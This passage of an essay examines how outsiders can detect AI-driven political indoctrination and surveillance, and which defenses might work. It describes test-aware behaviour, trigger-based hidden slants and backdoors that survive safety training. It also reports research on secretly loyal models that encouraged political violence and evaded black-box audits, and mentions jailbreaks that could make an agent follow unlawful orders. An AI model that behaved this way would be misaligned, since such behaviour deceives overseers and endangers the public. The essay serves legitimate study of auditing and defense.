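Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair take opposing sides of American politics, and a model scores well if it helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic published the requests and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test.

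The grader was another Claude model. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of a sample of pairs, while people doing a similar task agreed with each other 85% of the time. But graders can agree because they make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. Such responses resemble the deflection in Liu and colleagues' Chinese experiment.

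A high average can also hide a serious slant on one subject. A model that was completely one-sided on one of Anthropic's 150 topics would lose less than one percentage point. Grok's 96% is therefore compatible with the answers about South Africa that critics complained about. A ruler may care about only a few topics, such as his own record and the next election, so an auditor should report the scores on those topics separately.

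OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the test behind the company's claim that GPT-5 is less biased. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political angles. One of OpenAI's own models scores the answers for five faults, including personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. One-sided coverage was among the most common faults and would be the most useful for indoctrination.

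OpenAI also applied its test to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people ask about topics other than politics. In a billion responses, 0.01% would be 100,000. The share of political answers that were biased would be a better measure of indoctrination, but outsiders can't calculate it because only OpenAI has the conversations.

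Anthropic's 2026 election tests address a different problem, people using Claude to spread propaganda. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 90% and 94% of simulated influence operations. But an assistant could refuse to help with every such operation and still slant its own answers.

### No agreed neutral answer

Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias. In research described by Stanford's business school, more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they thought nearly all the models leaned left. These ratings are compatible with the high scores in Anthropic's test, because a model can help both parties equally well and still sound liberal to most readers.

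People also disagree about which distortions deserve attention. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the refusals that the Oversight Board measured with the FTC's worry about companies that secretly give ideological answers, a concern he considers speculative.

Matched requests avoid some of the argument over what counts as neutral. An auditor can check that an assistant will write a flyer about every president or about none, without knowing what a neutral flyer looks like. But equal treatment is a poor standard for questions such as whether a government has done a good job, because some governments have done better than others. For those questions, outsiders can compare an assistant's answers with its earlier ones. If its answers about a president become much more favorable the month after its maker wins a government contract, the company should explain the change, even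 if nobody agrees on the right answer.

### Different answers for different users

*When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Russian assistant Alice. The researchers asked the same three sensitive questions, always in English, from six countries in the western Balkans. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave fairly stable answers. Alice answered in Russian in some countries and refused to answer in others. Mehmeti doesn't claim this was deliberate, but the test shows that an audit run in one country may not reflect what people see in another.

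An auditor can imitate a location or a language, but she can't easily imitate ten years of conversations with one person. She could ask users to donate their chats, though the chats might reveal illnesses and family quarrels as well as political slant. Auditors also need to test the product people use. The Oversight Board tested the underlying models with its own simple system prompt, so its results wouldn't show a slant that a company had written into its consumer app's system prompt.

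### Slants that someone has hidden

A company could make its assistant behave well only during tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a laboratory test, which outside engineers discovered by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI models already sometimes generate text during safety tests saying that they seem to be in a test. A thousand nearly identical requests about presidents would be easy to recognize as a test, so auditors should mix them into ordinary tasks such as homework and travel plans.

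A slant could also appear only in rare conditions, such as the week before an election. If an auditor tests conversations at random, her chance of finding it is:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − share of conversations affected)^number of tests

If a model's slant affects one conversation in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding it. An outside tester would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. If a secret phrase triggers the slant, random testing may never find it.

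Researchers have studied this problem by training a hidden objective into a model and challenging teams of auditors to find it. Teams that could examine the model's training data or its internal workings found the objective within days, but a team that could only talk to the model failed. In other experiments, models trained to misbehave after a particular trigger kept doing so after further safety training. Like the team that failed, most outsiders can only talk to an assistant, and a government that had deliberately hidden a slant in it would have no reason to give them more access.

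An audit using matched requests can prove that a company broke a promise not to slant its assistant, but a clean result is much weaker evidence and can't prove that the company kept the promise.

### Proving that a surveillance system exists

Surveillance systems are hard to build in complete secrecy. Governments have to buy equipment, and many publish their contracts. Beraja and colleagues used such contracts to trace purchases of facial recognition in China. People can see cameras in the street. Suppliers advertise their successes, employees leak documents, and prosecutors sometimes have to tell a court how the police identified a suspect. Each of these sources has gaps, but outsiders can combine them to work out roughly what a police force owns.

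Visible signs are less reliable for software. Hong Kong's police added facial recognition to cameras already in place, so passers-by knew about the change only because the authorities had announced it. An intelligence service that uses a language model to read messages may not need any new equipment that outsiders could see.

### Proving how the police use it

Outsiders can't tell from a facial recognition contract whether officers search for murderers or protesters. They also can't assume that a ban has stopped the searches, since San Francisco's officers turned to neighboring forces after their city's ban. A court case such as Nikolay Glukhin's can prove a particular use, but his ruling took four years and doesn't show how many other demonstrators the Moscow metro's system identified. Statistical studies like Xu's can reveal a broader pattern, but they take years and need data that a government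 can stop publishing.

Even a model's supplier may be unable to check how a government uses it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public-sector work, testified that Claude ran there in an isolated system, and that Anthropic had no remote access, couldn't switch the model off, and couldn't update it without the Pentagon's knowledge and help. He was answering the government's claim that Anthropic could sabotage military systems. But if he is right, Anthropic also had no direct way to see whether the Pentagon was using Claude for mass surveillance. A supplier that runs its model in its own cloud could see more, unless the customer's secrecy rules prevented it.

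The Pentagon, by contrast, could watch how Claude was used but couldn't fully check how Anthropic had trained it. At a hearing in July 2026, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate one as it would a piece of hardware, Huamani reports. They had a legal reason to say so, but they were partly right. An engineer can compare a circuit board with its design, but nobody can read a model's political loyalties from its billions of parameters. The Pentagon can test how Claude behaves, with the same limits as any other auditor. Anthropic knew how it had trained the model but couldn't watch its use, and the public could check neither the training nor the use.

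### Logs, inspectors, courts and whistleblowers

A log can record who searched a surveillance system, when, for whom and why. If an independent body keeps its own copy, the agency can't quietly delete entries. An inspector can check a random sample instead of reading the whole log. By the formula above, if 1% of searches are improper, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the inspector also has to recognize it, which is hard if an officer looks up a protester's license plate and gives the reason as "investigation", because thousands of other entries look the same. Searches of an unlogged copy of the database won't appear in the log.

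Inspectors can get past some of these tricks by arriving unannounced, comparing searches with case files and questioning staff. They need a legal right to enter, security clearance and protection from dismissal. Protection from dismissal is the hardest to guarantee in a democracy whose checks are weakening, because a ruler who wants to misuse the system also has a reason to replace the inspector.

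Courts can demand records that nobody else can get. In the United States, a secret court supervises some foreign-intelligence surveillance. One of its opinions, released in 2023, showed that the FBI had improperly searched the resulting data for people connected with the 2020 racial-justice protests and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The checks worked in that officials found the searches, but the public didn't learn about the protest searches for almost three years, long enough for a ruler to have won an election.

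Whistleblowers can reveal programs that the formal checks have approved. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, a program the same secret court had allowed for years. Automation could make such disclosures rarer by reducing the number of people who know about a program. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 1,000 analysts knew, somebody would almost certainly report it, but if only ten engineers knew, the chance of a report would be less than 10%.

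Legislators who want a limit that outsiders can check should restrict what the police own where they can, because it is hard to observe how the police use their tools. Journalists can look for armed robots or a contract for city-wide facial recognition, but they can't watch every search. Deletion rules are harder to verify than they look, since an inspector can confirm that a database is empty but not that nobody copied the data first.

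An established autocracy has few independent courts or inspectors, so outsiders depend on contracts, leaks and exiles to learn about its surveillance. They can still test many of its AI assistants from abroad. The table compares what outsiders can detect. Except for the two percentages, its times and error levels are rough judgments.

| Tool | What outsiders can detect | Who can detect it | How soon | Chance of error |
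|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI indoctrination | Refusals to criticize particular leaders | Anyone who can use the assistant | Days or weeks | Low; the Oversight Board's software misjudged about 3% of a sample |
| AI indoctrination | Missing facts and slanted tone | Researchers who know the language and subject | Weeks or months | Moderate; human raters agreed 85% of the time in Anthropic's comparison |
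| AI indoctrination | Slant aimed at particular users | Users who share their chats, or researchers with company data | Months | High, because the sample may be unusual |
| AI indoctrination | Slant with a hidden trigger | Auditors with access to the training data or the model's internal workings | Days with full access, perhaps never without it | High; a clean result proves little |
| Automated repression | Cameras and published purchases | Journalists, researchers and residents | Days to months | Few false alarms, but secret software is easy to miss |
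| Automated repression | Use against a particular person | Defendants, lawyers and courts | Often years | Low for a proven case, but high as a guide to the total |
| Automated repression | A pattern of improper searches | Inspectors with complete logs and case files | Weeks or months after they get access | Moderate, or high if the agency controls the logs |
| Automated repression | Use inside a classified or isolated system | Cleared inspectors and whistleblowers | Years, or never | High; silence proves almost nothing |

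## Which defenses work against both dangers?

Defenders may not have to choose between the two dangers. The same kind of AI model can power a slanted assistant and an agent that carries out a ruler's orders, and only a few companies make the best models. Limiting what those models will do, or who can get them, could weaken both indoctrination and repression. This would be especially valuable if one can substitute for the other, because a ruler who loses only one may be as safe as before.

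### One training method for both jobs

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developer then aligns it, usually by having people or another AI model score its answers and adjusting it to give more answers like those that scored well. This method works whatever the scorers prefer, so a developer can use it to train a model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, to call protesters rioters, or to carry out every order from the president's office.

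*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes three stages at which a developer can control a model. It covers censorship and manipulation, but someone building an agent for police or military work could use the same stages. The examples in this table are invented.

| Stage | To slant an assistant | To make an enforcement agent obedient | To make either one safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training text | Leave out reports of a massacre | Leave out accounts of soldiers who refused orders | Leave out instructions for making weapons |
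| Training on scored answers | Reward praise of the ruler | Reward obeying him even when he breaks the law | Reward refusing unlawful orders |
| Adding instructions and filters during use | Tell it to call protesters rioters | Tell it that his orders come first | Block requests for a critic's home address |

Changing the training text alters a model most thoroughly, because a model can't repeat facts it never learned, but the developer has to train the model from scratch. Training on scored answers costs much less, but someone else can undo it with more training.

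Defenses that depend on a model's training wouldn't stop all automated repression. Facial recognition software compares faces and has no information about why the police want a match, so nobody can train it to refuse. The platform used in Xinjiang selects people for detention by fixed rules, so these defenses wouldn't affect it either. They matter for the AI agents that could replace analysts, officials and eventually police officers.

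### Conversations as evidence

An assistant's conversations can also become surveillance data. People tell assistants things they would never post in public, and another language model can read the stored conversations. OpenAI has already used a model to check the answers in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations for political bias. A similar model with different instructions could look for signs of disloyalty in what users write. Amodei warns that a powerful AI could search billions of conversations to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming", though he doesn't claim that any government has done this.

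Such a system would let indoctrination and repression reinforce each other. An assistant could notice that a user had doubts about the ruler, argue with him for several weeks, and report him to the police only if he didn't change his mind.

AI companies have good reasons to keep records of users' conversations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it can study and stop attempts to get around its safeguards. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic later agreed to report malicious activity to the US government. The safeguards are mainly meant to prevent misuse such as hacking, but a government looking for dissidents could demand the same records or stretch the meaning of "malicious".

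Deleting conversations sooner would protect dissidents but also make hackers harder to catch. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer don't need a company to delete their conversations, since no company has a copy.

### Does alignment research help censors?

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. A technique that keeps a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also keep it from discussing a massacre.

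Much of their evidence comes from China. Companies there reportedly prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for the tests the regulator requires, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists also watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. A separate filter had presumably checked the answer after the model wrote it. Companies elsewhere use the same kind of filter to catch dangerous content.

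These cases show that censors use alignment methods, but governments can also censor AI in other ways, such as banning a model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. The argument is stronger for indoctrination, because a ruler who wants people to consult an assistant every day needs it to be useful and fluent as well as loyal. Crude methods can undermine these qualities. When xAI told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", Grok also began praising Hitler. Better alignment methods could have given Musk the slant he wanted without the embarrassment.

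Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment research should continue, because unaligned models would help criminals and terrorists, and because mistakes will do more damage as AI systems act with less supervision. They also describe a libertarian argument that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's rules, are "freedom insurance" for people living under censorship. A student in Beijing might use one to learn about Tiananmen Square, but a police chief could also use one to get an AI enforcement agent to carry out an unlawful order it would otherwise refuse.

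Stopping research on making AI more reliable would probably hurt defenders more than it would hurt rulers who want to indoctrinate people. A slanted assistant is useful to a ruler even if it occasionally goes off message, so current methods are good enough for him. Defenders need armed machines to refuse to shoot protesters almost every time, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. The comparison is less clear for repression, because a ruler would be reckless to arm machines that might not obey him, so he also benefits from more reliable AI.

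### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Alignment methods could also produce AI that refuses to help a ruler break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents serve their users only within the law, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

Older proposals were to translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead have an AI agent read the laws as written, work out which ones apply, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They think current models can do some of this fairly reliably.

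The proposal extends an old rule about people to AI agents. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, the law of agency assumes that someone acting for an employer still has an independent duty to obey the law. Officials also know they could go to prison for a crime their boss ordered. An AI agent has no such fear, and its victims may have nobody to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have no remedy, because the agent isn't legally a person, the medical staff believed the forged note, and the state may be immune from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar agents from some government jobs unless someone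 had shown that they rigorously follow the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that this check should include cases in which the agent is told to break the law.

Law-following AI would do more against repression than against indoctrination. Unlawful detention is a crime in most democracies, but it is usually legal to praise the president or leave out an inconvenient fact. Forethought recommends broader rules that would cover more of the problem, such as requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups and barring government AI from serving partisan interests.

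There isn't much evidence yet that any of this would work. Several leading companies tell their agents to follow the law, but that doesn't prove an agent would refuse a president. The research is also young. Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a meeting of just over forty scholars, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls legal alignment an emerging field. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that no technical system can yet work out in real time who is liable when agents from several organizations act together. It also raises the question of how to resolve a conflict between agents working for the same organization.

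The greatest weakness of law-following agents is that they can be only as good as the law. China's law requires assistants to uphold official values, so a law-following agent there would help enforce the doctrine. The defense is much more useful in a democracy whose checks are weakening, because a leader would have to change the law openly before the agents would help him. But he could also take an open-weight model and train away its refusals, so the defense works only if the law also controls which models the police and army may use.

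A government could avoid these problems by not using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues are skeptical of this because agents could improve public services, governments may need trusted AI to supervise less trusted systems, and foreign rivals will use agents anyway. These are good reasons to allow agents in a tax office, but they don't show that an agent should be able to order an arrest.

### Checks for secret loyalties

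A model could pass every test of obedience to the law and still have a secret loyalty to one person or group. Forethought worries most about the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it, and the loyalty could eventually reach military systems without any other human knowing.

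In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small examples of secretly loyal models to see whether auditors could catch them. They trained three versions of the open-weight model Qwen to favor a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through political violence. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations that involved a different politician.

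The auditors could only talk to the models. They used five techniques, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and writing the start of an answer for the model to finish. When the auditors didn't know which politician the model served, all five techniques failed every time, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. The best technique succeeded in up to 17% of attempts when they knew the politician.

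Even a low success rate is useful because an auditor can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of finding the loyalty. In a country with one dominant leader, an auditor could also guess whom to ask about. But the success rate fell to about 3% at most when the researchers mixed the harmful training examples with a much larger number of ordinary ones.

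Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When one in eight conversations came from the harmful set, five of the seven with the highest rating were harmful. When only one in 32 did, one of the three with the highest rating was harmful. These counts are tiny, but a single suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation.

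A real attacker could be harder to catch. A slight preference for one party's arguments might not stand out in training data the way encouraging violence does. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to write training data that looks innocent to a monitor. On the other hand, they didn't test methods that examine a model's internal workings, and such methods had helped auditors find hidden objectives in earlier research.

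These checks are most useful against AI companies and in democracies, where a law or a large customer can require access to the training data. They would do little for citizens of an established autocracy, whose ruler can openly order that AI systems be loyal to him. He might welcome the checks, since they could reveal whether his engineers or a foreign supplier had built in a loyalty to someone else.

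### Several suppliers and wider access

Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that a few executives or officials can't keep them for themselves. Ball and Hackemann also want competition, because no model will be perfectly neutral and people need other models to compare it with.

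The benefit depends on how much of the force a plotter needs. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to him, independently of the others. With one supplier, he has a 5% chance of getting the whole drone army. If three suppliers each provide a third of the drones and he needs at least two of them:

chance = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

But if a third of the drones would be enough, he needs only one of the three suppliers, and his chance rises to about 14%. Adding suppliers therefore makes a coup less likely only if no single supplier's machines could carry it out. The suppliers must also be independent, which they aren't if they all build on the same open-weight model.

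Competition also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses unlawful work, just as the Pentagon found other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms. A law requiring every supplier to build in the same refusals would keep the benefits of competition without this drawback.

Wider access to capable models helps governments, and it would also let opposition parties, journalists and courts check official claims and look for misuse that a small staff would miss. But a police force can also use a capable model to read citizens' messages, and publishing a model's parameters gives the police a copy that the developer can't monitor or withdraw. Forethought instead proposes sharing capable systems with several groups while protecting versions without safeguards from theft and unauthorized use.

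Having several AI suppliers limits how much influence any one company's owner has. Democracies can start diversifying their suppliers with the next government contract. In established autocracies, having several suppliers makes little difference because the government can command them all.

### Chips and access to models

Amodei calls blocking sales of chips and chip-making tools to China "perhaps the most important single action" available. He reasons that chips are the main bottleneck for powerful AI, that China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive before China catches up. Supporters of the sales say that allowing them would spread American technology around the world. Amodei compares this to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He also has a commercial interest in blocking the sales,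 because he heads a company that competes with Chinese developers.

Chip controls don't depend on inspecting Chinese police stations or persuading Chinese companies to disobey their government. But they can't take away capabilities that already exist. China's police were using facial recognition effectively before 2020, and Hackenburg and colleagues made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Chip controls would do more to limit advanced forms of repression. Using AI to read 50 messages a day from each of a billion people, for example, would mean processing 50 billion messages a day, which takes a lot of computing power.

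Chip controls also don't prevent abuse within the United States, which would keep its own chips. Amodei therefore adds separate limits on what democracies may do. He also worries that non-democratic governments could seize large datacenters that foreign companies have built on their territory.

Controlling access to models is faster than controlling chips. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, took effect the day the company received it. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the order was in force from June 12 until June 30.

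A democracy could use the same power to cut off a ruler who rents AI for his police. In Anthropic's case, however, the stated concern was that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics and the weaknesses it had seen were minor. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

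The power to shut off models could also make AI companies more obedient to their own government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could have hurt the sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A leader who wanted a model to have a political slant could threaten a shutdown to get it, though this case doesn't show that anyone asked for one.

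Sobhan reports that the government can bring the restrictions back, and that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. More independent suppliers would make it harder for one government to control everyone's assistants. For similar reasons, autocrats may switch to open-weight models.

### Should shared defenses come first?

The case for shared defenses depends partly on whether the two tools are substitutes. Suppose the same sum could buy either a 60% chance of taking away a ruler's automated repression or a 30% chance of taking away both tools. The table uses invented probabilities that he loses power within ten years.

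| Situation | With both tools | Without repression | With neither tool | Gain from the specific defense | Gain from the shared defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools are substitutes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 60% × 0 = 0 points | 30% × 35 = 10.5 points |
| Repression does most of the work | 5% | 20% | 25% | 60% × 15 = 9 points | 30% × 20 = 6 points |

Shared defenses therefore appeal to people who don't know which danger is worse or who suspect that either tool would be enough. These defenses also need to be in place early. Forethought argues that its safeguards must exist by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them while taking over, but thinks that removing some would require other people's consent. Leaders might also never consider seizing power if no clear opportunity arose. Even powerful people can't be sure who would win,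 so they have a reason to agree to limits on one another.

The main objection to general measures is that they are slow and leave specific abuses unregulated. It is weaker for chip controls, which can take effect within days, and for supplier rules, which an agency can write into its next contract. But it is serious for law-following AI and for audits of secret loyalties, which still need years of research. Meanwhile, American agencies can buy people's location records today, and police can search for protesters with software that cannot refuse.

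Law-following AI also can't replace specific laws, because an agent that obeys the law will buy those location records if buying them is legal. Banning the purchases would restrain human officers now and give AI agents a reason to refuse later.
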